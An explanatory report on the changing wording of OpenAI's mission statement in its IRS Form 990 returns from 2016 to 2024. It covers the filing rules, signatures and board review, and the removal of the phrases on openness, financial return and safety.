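# OpenAI's mission statements in its IRS Form 990 filings, 2016 to 2024

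## What is a Form 990, and where does it state OpenAI's mission?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit and still has a nonprofit at the top. Like most US charities, that nonprofit files a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The form includes a space for the organization's mission. OpenAI's nine returns for tax years 2016 to 2024 used six different wordings in that space, and in 2026 journalists and bloggers began comparing them. They paid most attention to the removal of a promise to share plans openly, a phrase about financial return, and the word "safely". How much to read into those edits depends partly on what a Form 990 is, who approves it, and what the IRS asks for in that space.

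OpenAI's nonprofit files the Form 990s. It is a Delaware corporation, formed in 2015 as OpenAI Inc. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company that limited investors' returns and gave the nonprofit a claim on any profit left over. In an October 2025 recapitalization, the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company committed to a stated public benefit as well as to profit). The nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26% in the new company.

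OpenAI, Inc. is a 501(c)(3) organization, named after the section of the tax code that exempts it from federal income tax. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, in the news organization's database of nonprofit filings, lists the qualifying purposes: religious, educational, charitable, scientific and literary work, testing for public safety, some amateur sport, and preventing cruelty to children or animals. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

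Form 990 is the full-length version of the annual return that tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), an organization must generally file it if it has at least $200,000 in gross receipts or $500,000 in total assets. OpenAI's nonprofit had only $44,485 in revenue for 2022, but it had to file the full form because it ended the year with $18.8 million in assets.

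Federal law requires both the IRS and the filer to make a completed Form 990 public, except for certain details about donors. The filer must either supply copies on request or post the form online. The IRS warns filers that some people rely on the form as their main or only source of information about an organization.

### The 2023 return, part by part

OpenAI's Form 990 for 2023, officially titled *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, is easy to use because OpenAI put everything where a reader would look for it.

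Part I, on the first page, is a summary. Line 1 gives the mission in two sentences. The lines below it list three voting directors at the end of the year, two employees during the year, $5.4 million in revenue, and $2.9 million in expenses. These figures are small for OpenAI because they cover only the nonprofit. With some exceptions, the IRS does not let a filer include a separate organization's accounts in its own return, so the business that sells ChatGPT appears mostly as a list of company names in Schedule R, the attachment for related organizations.

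Part III covers what the organization did. Its line 1 is the second mission line, and in the 2023 return OpenAI repeated the text from Part I word for word. Line 4a is a much longer program description. OpenAI begins it with the nonprofit's grants to universities, journalism programs and charities, which make up all but about $34,000 of the $2,675,937 in expenses reported there. It then describes what it achieved "through its control" of the for-profit companies, including GPT-4, free access to ChatGPT and its safety research. The nonprofit does not report those companies' costs, so the $2.7 million does not include the cost of developing GPT-4. OpenAI ends the description with a sentence about what it is working towards, so it also states an aim outside the mission lines.

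Schedule O is the attachment for explanations that do not fit elsewhere, and every filer must include it. In its 2023 return, OpenAI used Schedule O to explain who elects the directors, how it reviews the form, and how it protects its tax exemption. It also gave the dates on which directors and chief executives started and left in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman and he then returned.

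A filer can also put its whole mission statement in Schedule O. OpenAI did this in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, where both mission lines read "See Schedule O", so the first page of that return does not state the mission.

### What the IRS wants on each mission line

The IRS has different rules for the two lines. For Part I, it tells filers to describe either the mission or the year's most significant activities, "whichever the organization wishes to highlight", so an organization can follow the instructions without stating its mission there.

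Part III is stricter, because the IRS asks for the mission as it stands in the organization's mission statement or "as otherwise adopted by the organization's governing body", which for OpenAI means the board of directors. If the board has never adopted a mission or ratified one after the fact, the filer should write "None".

These instructions are the 2025 edition, written for returns one year later than the last of OpenAI's nine. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Annual Reporting Requirements*, a set of questions and answers last updated in February 2012, has the same rule: filers should report a mission only if their governing body has adopted it, and otherwise leave the line blank. It also explains that the mission appears twice on the form because Part I is a snapshot of the rest. Filers should complete Part I last and can take its line 1 from their answer in Part III. Since the adoption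 rule was the same in 2012 and 2025, it very likely applied to all nine returns.

Nonprofit Issues, a publication on nonprofit law, says that most people who prepare these returns "probably ignore" the instruction to write "None". A mission on the Part III line should mean that OpenAI's directors adopted those words at some point, but if preparers ignore the instruction, it is weaker evidence that they did. OpenAI records no vote on the wording in Schedule O of its 2022, 2023 and 2024 returns, and a preparer could have copied the text from the previous year's return or from a website.

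### Who signs it, and who checks it first

An officer must sign the Form 990, declaring under penalties of perjury that it is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief. The IRS accepts the signature of the president, a vice president, the treasurer, the chief accounting officer or another authorized corporate officer. OpenAI's 2022 return names Chris Clark, the secretary and treasurer, as the officer, and Altman signed the 2023 return on November 13, 2024. A paid preparer also signs. Fontanello Duffield & Otake, an outside accounting firm in San Francisco, prepared the three most recent returns.

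Federal tax law does not require a board to review the form. The IRS only asks filers to describe whatever process they have, and OpenAI's has changed. For 2022, the accounting team went through the return with the secretary and the outside preparer, the secretary presented it to the board, and the full board reviewed and approved it. For 2023, the board's Audit Committee, which OpenAI says consists solely of independent directors, approved the return, and every director then received a copy before filing. OpenAI describes the same process for 2024.

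A full board that approves a complete return has arguably ratified the mission printed in it. If only a committee approves the return and the other directors receive copies, there is less basis for calling the text the board's own. The directors may well have adopted the 2024 wording separately, but the return is not evidence that they did.

### The gap between the year and the signature

A Form 990 for a calendar year is due on May 15 of the next year, and a filer can get an automatic extension by submitting Form 8868. OpenAI usually signs in November, more than ten months after the tax year ends, and it can change a lot in that time.

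OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the latest of the nine, mixes information from two dates. It covers January 1 to December 31, 2024, but Altman signed it on November 17, 2025, twenty days after the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation. The new name is at the top, and somebody seems to have run a find-and-replace on the old name in the program description. The program called "OpenAI Scholars" in the 2023 return is now "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", and the nonprofit is now the governing body for "all of OpenAI Foundation", which literally means that it governs itself. But in Schedule R, OpenAI still describes the for-profit companies as having the capped-profit structure, which was correct for 2024 but out of date by the time Altman signed.

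The IRS tells filers to answer for the tax year unless it specifies otherwise. It makes exceptions for a few items, such as the website address, which should be current on the day of filing, but not for the mission. Strictly, then, the 2024 return should give the mission as it stood in 2024. In practice, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the text dates from that year or from the weeks before the signature. Altman signed the previous return, with the older and longer mission, in November 2024. If OpenAI kept the line current at each filing, it changed the wording at some point in the twelve months between the two signatures, most of which were in 2025.

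### Does the mission line have legal force?

Exemption under section 501(c)(3) depends on the purposes written into an organization's governing documents and on what the organization actually does. Tax lawyers call these the organizational test and the operational test, and the application for 501(c)(3) status covers them in separate parts. The IRS instructions for Form 1024, the application for other kinds of exempt organization, ask for details of past, present and planned activities and generally don't accept a mission statement instead. The IRS has also told filers that the mission on Form 990 may include their specific exempt purposes but is not the place for the standard charitable language of an organizing document. Editing the mission on Form 990 therefore doesn't change an organization's legal purposes. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, software developer and blogger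 Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the mission field "has actual legal weight to it", because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organization is sticking to its mission and deserves to stay exempt. This is about half right, and easier to defend if "weight" just means evidence. An officer signs the form under penalties of perjury, the IRS receives it every year, and an examiner who found the mission badly at odds with the organization's conduct would have a reason to investigate further.

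Another line on the form comes closer to what Willison had in mind. On line 4 of Part VI, filers must report significant changes to their governing documents, and the IRS counts a change to the exempt purposes or mission in those documents as significant. A new mission statement that the board adopts by resolution, without touching the documents, does not count. OpenAI answered "No" for 2023. For 2024 it answered "Yes", and the only change it explained in Schedule O was the new name. So OpenAI rewrote its mission line between those two returns without reporting any change to the mission in its governing documents. That does not quite settle it, because the instructions limit the question to changes made before the end of the tax year, and any amendment made during the October 2025 recapitalization could wait for the 2025 return. (The name change could have waited too, and OpenAI reported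 it anyway.)

OpenAI also does not use the mission line when it explains in Schedule O why it keeps its tax exemption. It says that it controls the for-profit subsidiaries, that their governing documents must put "exempt purposes" ahead of maximizing profits for the other participants, and that their contracts with the nonprofit must be at arm's length or on better terms for the nonprofit. OpenAI does mention the mission in the program description, where it writes that each related organization is "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission". If so, the mission has legal consequences inside the group, but they would come from the subsidiaries' own agreements, which OpenAI does not quote in the return.

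Readers could answer most of these questions from OpenAI's governing documents, but OpenAI has become less forthcoming with them. Form 990 filers must tell the IRS whether they make their governing documents, conflict of interest policy and financial statements public. OpenAI answered for 2022 that documents were available on request, but for 2023 and 2024 it answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

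## What did the mission lines say in each return from 2016 to 2024?

OpenAI worded its mission six different ways in the nine returns. It used one text for 2016 and 2017, a shorter one for 2018 and 2019, a lightly edited version of that for 2020, a rewritten one for 2021, an edited version of the 2021 text for 2022 and 2023, and a single sentence for 2024.

The mission lines for 2020, 2023 and 2024 come from copies of the returns themselves. The text for 2016 and 2018 comes from Siviq, a website that republishes data from electronically filed returns, and the Part III line for 2021 comes from Intellispect, a similar site. For 2017, 2019 and 2022, the wording comes from two compilations published in February 2026: Willison's, and a year-by-year list by a Fortune editor, Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The "6 times" in that title counts wordings,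 not changes. The two compilations agree about those three years, and their text for 2022 matches the 2023 return, so a serious error is unlikely.

### 2016 and 2017

In its 2016 return, OpenAI stated a "goal"; it did not use the word "mission" on these lines until the 2021 return. The goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and to do this while "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI predicted that AI "will help shape the 21st century", and it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also said it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

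Siviq's 2016 page also shows a shorter text near the top, without the openness sentence, but this is not the 2016 wording. Both mission lines in the underlying data have the longer text.

The opening sentence of the 2016 text comes from OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement, with only "our goal" changed to "OpenAIs goal". The other two sentences are not in the announcement, although one resembles a passage there. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the return, OpenAI wanted to distribute AI's *benefits* widely and evenly. This is arguably a smaller promise, since a company can share the benefits of a system without letting anybody else run it.

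OpenAI reused the goal sentence in other official documents. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it gave the IRS the same goal when it applied for tax-exempt status in 2016. In its California charity registration, OpenAI (2017) used nearly the same text as in the Form 990, but in the third person. The California version also introduced the openness sentence with "To that end", which made openness a means to safe AI and widely shared benefits. The Form 990 omits that phrase.

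Some apostrophes are missing from the returns, which can affect text searches. The 2016 return has "OpenAIs goal" and "Were trying", yet "AI's benefits" is correct in the same paragraph. The errors continue through 2024, even in newly written sentences. Dashes are missing too, and in the 2024 program description the name of OpenAI's video model Sora runs into the next word as "Soraa". The filing software probably dropped curly apostrophes and other special characters.

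### 2018 and 2019

For 2018, OpenAI deleted the 24-word sentence about openness and left the other 64 words unchanged. It used the same text for 2019.

Chris Clark, then chief operating officer and secretary, signed the 2018 return on November 15, 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. In that return, which omitted the openness sentence, OpenAI wrote that the controller and the chief operating officer would first review the form with the preparer, and that the chief operating officer would then present it to the board's finance committee for approval. OpenAI did not describe a vote by the full board. It also answered "No" to the form's question about significant changes to its governing documents.

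### 2020

OpenAI made small edits to the mission statement in its 2020 return. It cut "as a whole" after "humanity", replaced "We think" with "OpenAI believes", and deleted "we" before "want to help the world build safe AI technology". It left "want" unchanged, although the new third-person subject requires "wants".

The loss of "as a whole" probably means little. "Humanity" and "humanity as a whole" mean nearly the same thing, and someone shortening a long sentence might well cut the extra words. The same paragraph still included OpenAI's promise to distribute benefits widely and evenly, so little was lost even if the longer phrase ruled out benefits that go only to some people.

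In the program description of its 2020 return, OpenAI wrote that its advances were moving it towards its mission, "which is the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. On the mission line at the top of the same page, OpenAI still gave its "goal" as advancing "digital intelligence". The program description was closer to what OpenAI later put on its mission lines.

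### 2021

This was the largest rewrite before 2024. The text grew by only two words, from 60 to 62, but OpenAI replaced much of the old wording, as the Part III line on Intellispect shows:

- The "goal" became a "mission".
- "Advance digital intelligence" became "build general-purpose artificial intelligence".
- Where OpenAI had sought the way "most likely to benefit" humanity, it now wrote of AI that "benefits humanity".
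- The prediction that AI would help shape the century became a belief that it "has the potential to have a profound, positive impact on the world".
- Instead of wanting "to help the world build" safe AI technology, OpenAI now aimed "to develop and responsibly deploy" it.

The only other change was grammatical, from "and ensure that AI's benefits are" to "ensuring that its benefits are". OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return, the words "safe AI technology", and the promise to distribute the benefits widely and evenly.

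Willison read the change from "most likely to benefit" to "benefits" as a gain in confidence. That is fair for the first sentence, but OpenAI made the next one less confident by replacing an unqualified prediction about the century with a statement about potential.

OpenAI added that "the companys goal" was to develop and deploy safe AI, which is odd wording for a charity's tax return. The filer was a nonprofit with six employees and $11,728 in revenue for the year, and in the program description OpenAI used "company" for the capped-profit business, OpenAI, L.P. Read literally, the nonprofit's mission statement includes the goal of its for-profit subsidiary. More likely, the writer was thinking of the whole group and didn't consider which legal entity was filing.

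OpenAI again gave its mission in the program description as developing artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity. By this point the mission line was close to that, but it used "general-purpose artificial intelligence" instead of AGI.

### 2022 and 2023

OpenAI made three small edits for 2022. It added "(AI)" after "artificial intelligence", changed "the companys goal" to "our goal", and added "safely", making its mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". Because OpenAI kept "safe AI technology", the 2022 text is the first to mention safety twice.

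The new word is easy to miss when skimming the 2022 form because OpenAI put that year's text in Schedule O. For 2023, OpenAI put the whole text back on the two mission lines without changing it. The text is 63 words long, one more than the 2021 version.

### 2024

In its return for 2024, OpenAI replaced all of this with one sentence on both mission lines: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

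Nine of those thirteen words were already in the first sentence of the 2023 text, and the four new ones are "ensure", "general", "all" and "of". OpenAI cut the other 54 words of the 2023 text, including the phrase on financial return, both mentions of safety, the language on responsible deployment and on wide and even distribution, and its stated belief about AI's impact on the world. Replacing "build" with "ensure" changed the mission from making a technology to bringing about an outcome, whoever makes the technology.

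The phrase "all of humanity" had a near precedent in the returns. OpenAI ended its 2023 program description with a reference to AI that "benefits all humanity", and it did so again in 2024. It had also used much the same wording as the short text in its Charter since 2018. On October 28, 2025, the day of the recapitalization, OpenAI's board chair gave the mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

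### Which phrases appear in which years

The table covers the mission lines only, or Schedule O for 2022. The word counts treat a hyphenated word as one.

| Phrase | 2016–17 | 2018–19 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022–23 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "openly share our plans and capabilities" | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| "as a whole" | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| "digital intelligence" | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
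| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| "safe AI technology" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| "widely and evenly distributed" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| "responsibly deploy" | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| "safely" | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| "artificial general intelligence" | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
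| "all of humanity" | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Number of words | 88 | 64 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 13 |

The phrase on financial return, "safe AI technology" and "widely and evenly distributed" each appeared in the first eight returns, and OpenAI dropped all three in the 2024 return. "Safely", which got much of the attention in 2026, appeared in only two. No phrase in the table appeared in all nine returns, but the idea that some kind of machine intelligence should benefit humanity did.

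### When OpenAI signed the returns

Clark signed the 2018 return on November 15, 2019, and the 2020 return on November 15, 2021. OpenAI submitted the 2021 return on November 15, 2022, according to the date on ProPublica's copy of that return's Schedule R, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022). Altman signed the 2023 return on November 13, 2024, and the 2024 return on November 17, 2025.

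OpenAI files on or very close to the extended deadline of November 15, which moved to Monday the 17th in 2025 because the 15th was a Saturday. The signing date is therefore little evidence of when anybody settled on the wording.

If OpenAI updated the mission line whenever it filed, it would have made the 2021 rewrite between November 2021 and November 2022. It would have added "safely" in the twelve months before November 15, 2023, the extended deadline for the 2022 return. That period began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If OpenAI instead followed the IRS instructions strictly and gave the mission as it stood during the tax year, both edits are up to a year older.

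### The return for 2025

With the extension, the return for tax year 2025 was due on November 16, 2026. No copy appears to be public as of early December. In January 2026, ProPublica listed the returns for 2016 to 2024, including the 2024 return that Altman had signed about two months earlier, so the 2025 return may well appear there in early 2027.

The mission line probably won't change much in the next return. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the board chair (Taylor, 2026), gave the foundation's mission in the words of the 2024 return, apart from a missing "that". Anyone who wants to check before the next return is published can ask the OpenAI Foundation for a copy.

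## How did the promise to share openly and help the world build AI disappear?

OpenAI removed these promises from its mission statement in two steps. It dropped the sentence about openly sharing its plans from the 2018 return. In the 2021 return, it replaced helping "the world build safe AI technology" with developing and deploying that technology itself. OpenAI had probably changed how it worked before it made either edit.

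### What OpenAI had promised

In the 2016 text, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". This is a statement of intent, so "promise" is slightly too strong a word for it. It covers plans and capabilities rather than code, trained models or research papers.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which it filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, was more concrete. It stated that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing the code so that anybody can use and modify it. But "seek to" and "when applicable" let OpenAI decide when the commitment applied. Unlike the mission line, the certificate also sets out the charity's legal purposes. OpenAI attached a copy to its California charity registration, *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

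OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents for 2018, so the open-source clause was apparently still in force at the end of that year. If so, deleting the sentence from the tax return did not release OpenAI from any legal commitment.

OpenAI's work in its first year fitted the wording reasonably well. Its 2016 program description, which Siviq reproduces, lists the beta version of OpenAI Gym (a public toolkit for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error), nearly half a dozen research papers, and a machine learning conference that the participants organized themselves.

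### The January 2016 email

Some of OpenAI's founders expected the openness to be temporary. In March 2024, OpenAI published several of their early emails in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018. In one, dated January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's research director, discussed an article that questioned whether AI should be open. He worried that unsafe AI might be easier to build than safe AI, in which case publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough computing hardware.

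Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He argued that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied that he agreed.

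Sutskever wrote this about three weeks after OpenAI's launch and five days before the charity received its first assets. OpenAI later included the openness sentence in both its 2016 return and its California registration, so its public wording differed from at least some private thinking almost from the start.

The filings may still have been sincere. Sutskever was not a director of the charity in 2016, and a single email to colleagues doesn't establish a policy. He also favored sharing at the time, so in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI could truthfully write that it wanted to share its plans. The words "along the way" are harder to defend, because he expected OpenAI to share less over time. OpenAI also selected these emails while defending itself in court, to show that Musk had known and agreed, so they may not represent what the founders usually wrote to each other.

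In 2018, OpenAI deleted the sentence about sharing plans but kept the one about distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, which is close to Sutskever's definition of "open". That sentence remained in the filings until the 2024 return.

### The 2018 return

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI was publicly making part of Sutskever's argument, for the same kind of reason.

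OpenAI listed the Charter as its first accomplishment in the 2018 program description, according to Siviq's copy, and the mission lines of the same return do not include the openness sentence. The Charter may well be part of the explanation, but it does not seem to have prompted an immediate edit. The 2017 return was not due until May 15, 2018, about a month after the Charter appeared, and OpenAI usually files in November. Unless OpenAI filed unusually early that year, it repeated the openness sentence in that return after warning the public in the Charter that it would publish less.

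In February 2019, nine months before Chris Clark signed the 2018 return on November 15, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but withheld the full version. It said people could use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, then released larger versions in May and August.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, which it had become famous for withholding, on November 5, ten days before Clark signed. GPT-2 is therefore weaker evidence of a closed OpenAI than it first appears, but it does show that OpenAI had stopped sharing its work by default and started to decide case by case.

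The other event was the creation of the capped-profit company in March 2019, which shrank the nonprofit. According to its returns, the nonprofit spent $51.5 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019. It had 113 employees in 2018 and reported 11 in its 2020 return. By the time Clark signed, most of the research had moved to a company that could take money from investors, who might not want competitors to see all of its plans.

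So OpenAI had a safety reason and a commercial reason to drop the sentence, and it gave neither in the return. If it followed the IRS instructions and gave its mission as of 2018, then of the Charter, GPT-2 and the capped-profit company, only the Charter came early enough to explain the edit. If OpenAI wrote the line when it filed, all three could have contributed.

The deletion looks deliberate, because OpenAI removed one complete sentence, left the other 64 words alone, and had publicly announced a change of policy on the subject of that sentence. But it could have been ordinary tidying, since the form asks for a brief description and the last sentence is the easiest to cut.

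Clark was an officer both before and after the edit. The California registration, which includes the openness sentence, lists him as president and is signed under that title. He signed the 2018 return as chief operating officer and secretary. This makes it less likely that a newcomer dropped the sentence without knowing its history, but Clark may not have written the return he signed.

### GPT-3 and the 2021 rewrite

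OpenAI kept the phrase about helping "the world build safe AI technology" for two more returns, 2019 and 2020. By the 2020 return, the phrase poorly described its main work.

In the 2020 program description, OpenAI reported that it had introduced GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), up from 1.5 billion. OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 but not the model itself. It offered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model running on OpenAI's computers. The API was in private beta for "select, approved developers", who had to follow OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI reviewed every app before it went live.

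OpenAI could argue that this did help the world, since developers could use GPT-3 in their own products, but it did not give them the means to build a model like GPT-3 themselves. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who broke its rules, which it could not do to people who had downloaded GPT-2. This control is a safety advantage, and it also makes a model much easier to charge for.

OpenAI was still sharing some of its work. In the same program description, it listed Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons in AI models respond to, which it had made to help other researchers. It also supported a Scholars program whose participants each completed an open-source project.

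Clark signed the 2020 return on November 15, 2021, about a year and a half after the API launched. Three days later, OpenAI removed the API's waiting list. OpenAI changed the mission line only in the next return, submitted on November 15, 2022, where the goal became to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology".

By November 2022, this description was accurate. OpenAI had opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to the public that September and was two weeks from releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI also wrote about deployment in its 2022 program description. It said it had deployed DALL·E 2 "iteratively", offered ChatGPT as part of its "approach to iterative deployment", and given researchers early access to its models to study "responsible deployment". This suggests that someone chose the wording of the 2021 mission line in 2022, when people at OpenAI were already using this language. The evidence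 is thin, though, because OpenAI had also written about deployment in its 2018 Charter.

The new line is further from what OpenAI told the IRS when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. According to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, OpenAI wrote in its application that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and did not plan "to play any role" in developing commercial products. The change from "help the world build" to "develop and responsibly deploy" fits a shift from doing research and leaving products to others to having products of its own, although the mission line does not mention selling anything.

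OpenAI had announced in its Charter, four years before it filed the 2021 return, that it would try to build the technology itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the passage: "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI added that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Its rewritten mission line for 2021 included something like the first idea and left out the second, so the tax return no longer mentioned helping others build AI. OpenAI did not withdraw that part of the Charter when it made the edit.

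OpenAI also replaced "most likely to benefit" with "benefits" in the 2021 return. This may reflect growing confidence, as Willison thought, but it also follows from the change of verb from "advance" to "build". Advancing a technology "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" involves choosing between ways of doing it, and being open is one possible way. The new wording, about building AI that benefits humanity, describes the finished product, so it gives readers less reason to ask whether OpenAI is developing AI in the right way.

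OpenAI later shared less about its models, even when it published papers on them. Its 2020 tax return gave GPT-3's parameter count. Its 2023 program description listed the GPT-4 Technical Report as an example of the "widely-impactful research" it had published, but that report withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

### Who could have made the 2021 edit?

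In Schedule O of its 2021 return, OpenAI wrote that its accounting team would review the form with the secretary and the outside preparer, and that the secretary would then present it to "the board or their designee". The directors might therefore not have seen the return's rewrite of the mission line, the largest before 2024, if they had named a designee. OpenAI did not mention board approval in that schedule, but it did the following year.

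ProPublica lists Clark as secretary and treasurer for 2021, so he probably presented the return. None of this shows who wrote the text. It could have been an accountant, a lawyer, a communications employee or a director, and OpenAI has apparently never explained it. The order of events suggests that OpenAI changed its practice before its wording, but it doesn't establish that the first change led to the second, or that the directors discussed openness when the wording changed.

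### The documents that stopped being available

OpenAI made a similar change to its Schedule O answer about public access to its governing documents and other records. This answer gives some evidence of how far the text could lag behind the practice. OpenAI wrote "Documents available upon request" for 2016 and gave the same answer for 2018, in that year's Schedule O, *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, and again for 2020 and 2022.

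In January 2024, the magazine Wired reported that OpenAI had refused its request for the documents. According to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024), a summary by another news site, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix indicated that the policy had changed in 2022 and that the company now followed industry standards by not distributing internal documents.

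If that date is right, OpenAI's answer in the 2022 return was already out of date when it filed. The extended deadline for that return was November 15, 2023, about two months before Wired's report. The full board had reviewed and approved the return, and an officer has to sign under penalties of perjury. Most likely, somebody copied the line from the previous year and nobody noticed. The answer doesn't specify any documents, so OpenAI may instead have been referring to fewer documents than the question covers.

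If the whole board could miss an incorrect answer about public access, an old sentence in the mission statement about helping the world build AI could easily have outlasted the policy behind it by a few years. A phrase's presence in a return is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI still meant it. Changes to the wording are better evidence of what OpenAI intended, because somebody had to make them.

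In the 2023 return, which Altman signed ten months after Wired's report, OpenAI corrected the answer and stated that it would make no documents public "except as required by law". Wired's report may have prompted this, but OpenAI was also changing its governance at the time. In the 2022 return it had promised a whistleblower policy "as part of an overall governance update". In the 2023 return it also rewrote its account of who reviews the form, but kept its answer about the conflict of interest policy word for word.

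The new policy does not affect documents that OpenAI has already had to hand over. California required OpenAI to attach its certificate of incorporation and bylaws when it registered there in 2017, and copies of both are online. The bylaws required OpenAI's secretary to give copies of both documents to members and directors who asked for them, but made no such commitment to the public.

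## How long did "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" last?

OpenAI kept this phrase in its returns for 2016 through 2023 and dropped it in the return for 2024. In March 2019, it created a company to raise money from investors. It signed six returns containing the phrase after that, the last in November 2024.

### What the phrase meant in 2015

The phrase comes from OpenAI's launch announcement and was a fair description at the time. OpenAI was a charity with no shareholders and planned to rely on donations, so its researchers could pick projects without worrying about whether the results would sell.

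The phrase did not rule out earning money. OpenAI wrote only that it had no *need* to generate a financial *return*, which normally means a profit for investors. A charity that sold something to cover its costs could have written the same. The phrase is also compatible with borrowing, because a lender is owed repayment but has no claim on profits. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's assets included a $10 million loan from Altman when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. The loan was gone by the end of that year, when the charity's total liabilities were under $100,000.

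OpenAI had no investors to satisfy, but it was still constrained by a need for money. At launch it announced $1 billion in pledges, but the contributions that ProPublica lists from the returns add up to only $130.5 million for 2016 to 2019. The best year was 2018, at $49.9 million, but $20 million of that was a 2017 pledge that arrived late, according to Schedule O. OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018 and ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million, or about two weeks' spending.

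### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion before the nonprofit got any excess from that stake.

Whether the phrase was still true depends on what "need" means. OpenAI had no legal need to generate a return. It warned investors in their paperwork that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and would put the mission first. But a practical need is hard to deny, because OpenAI could not get billions of dollars from donors, investors wanted at least a chance of a return, and OpenAI would have to go back to them for more. Even with a cap on their returns, investors still had to expect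 to earn something.

People noticed the tension immediately. Irpan wrote the blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the day after the announcement, but did not publish it until 2020 because it was a touchy subject and "lots of people were yelling" (Irpan, 2020).

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI wrote then that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It planned to cover them by licensing some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Four months later, Clark signed the 2018 return, which still contained the phrase. OpenAI went on to build products as well, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment that news outlets put at $10 billion. OpenAI kept the phrase in the two returns it filed after that.

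### How OpenAI explained the for-profit arm to the IRS

Form 990 filers must report whether they took part in a joint venture with a taxable entity and, if so, whether they followed a written policy to protect their tax exemption. OpenAI's explanation in Schedule O is the closest the returns come to reconciling its mission with its business. In its 2020 return, OpenAI wrote that it had contributed assets to the partnership and had no written policy, but had taken "extensive steps" to safeguard its exemption, including requiring a partnership agreement that put exempt purposes ahead of "maximizing profits for the other participants". OpenAI repeated this for 2021, and the same priority rule remains in the 2024 return.

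The rule is weaker than the similar phrase in the mission statement, because an organization can put its charitable purposes ahead of *maximizing* profits and still need to make a profit. OpenAI's answer, including the part about profits, closely follows a list of example safeguards in the IRS instructions for this question. It is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's lawyers or accountants knew what the IRS wanted, and weaker evidence of how the companies made decisions. For 2024, OpenAI ticked "Yes" to following a written policy but explained in Schedule O that it did not have one.

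OpenAI dropped one of its safeguards from the 2023 return. In the 2020 and 2021 returns, it wrote that it prevented the partnership from engaging in activities that would jeopardize the nonprofit's tax exemption. In the 2022 return, it extended this to activities "otherwise contrary to the Organization's exempt purpose". In the 2023 return, it wrote instead that it had set up a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through to the Organization".

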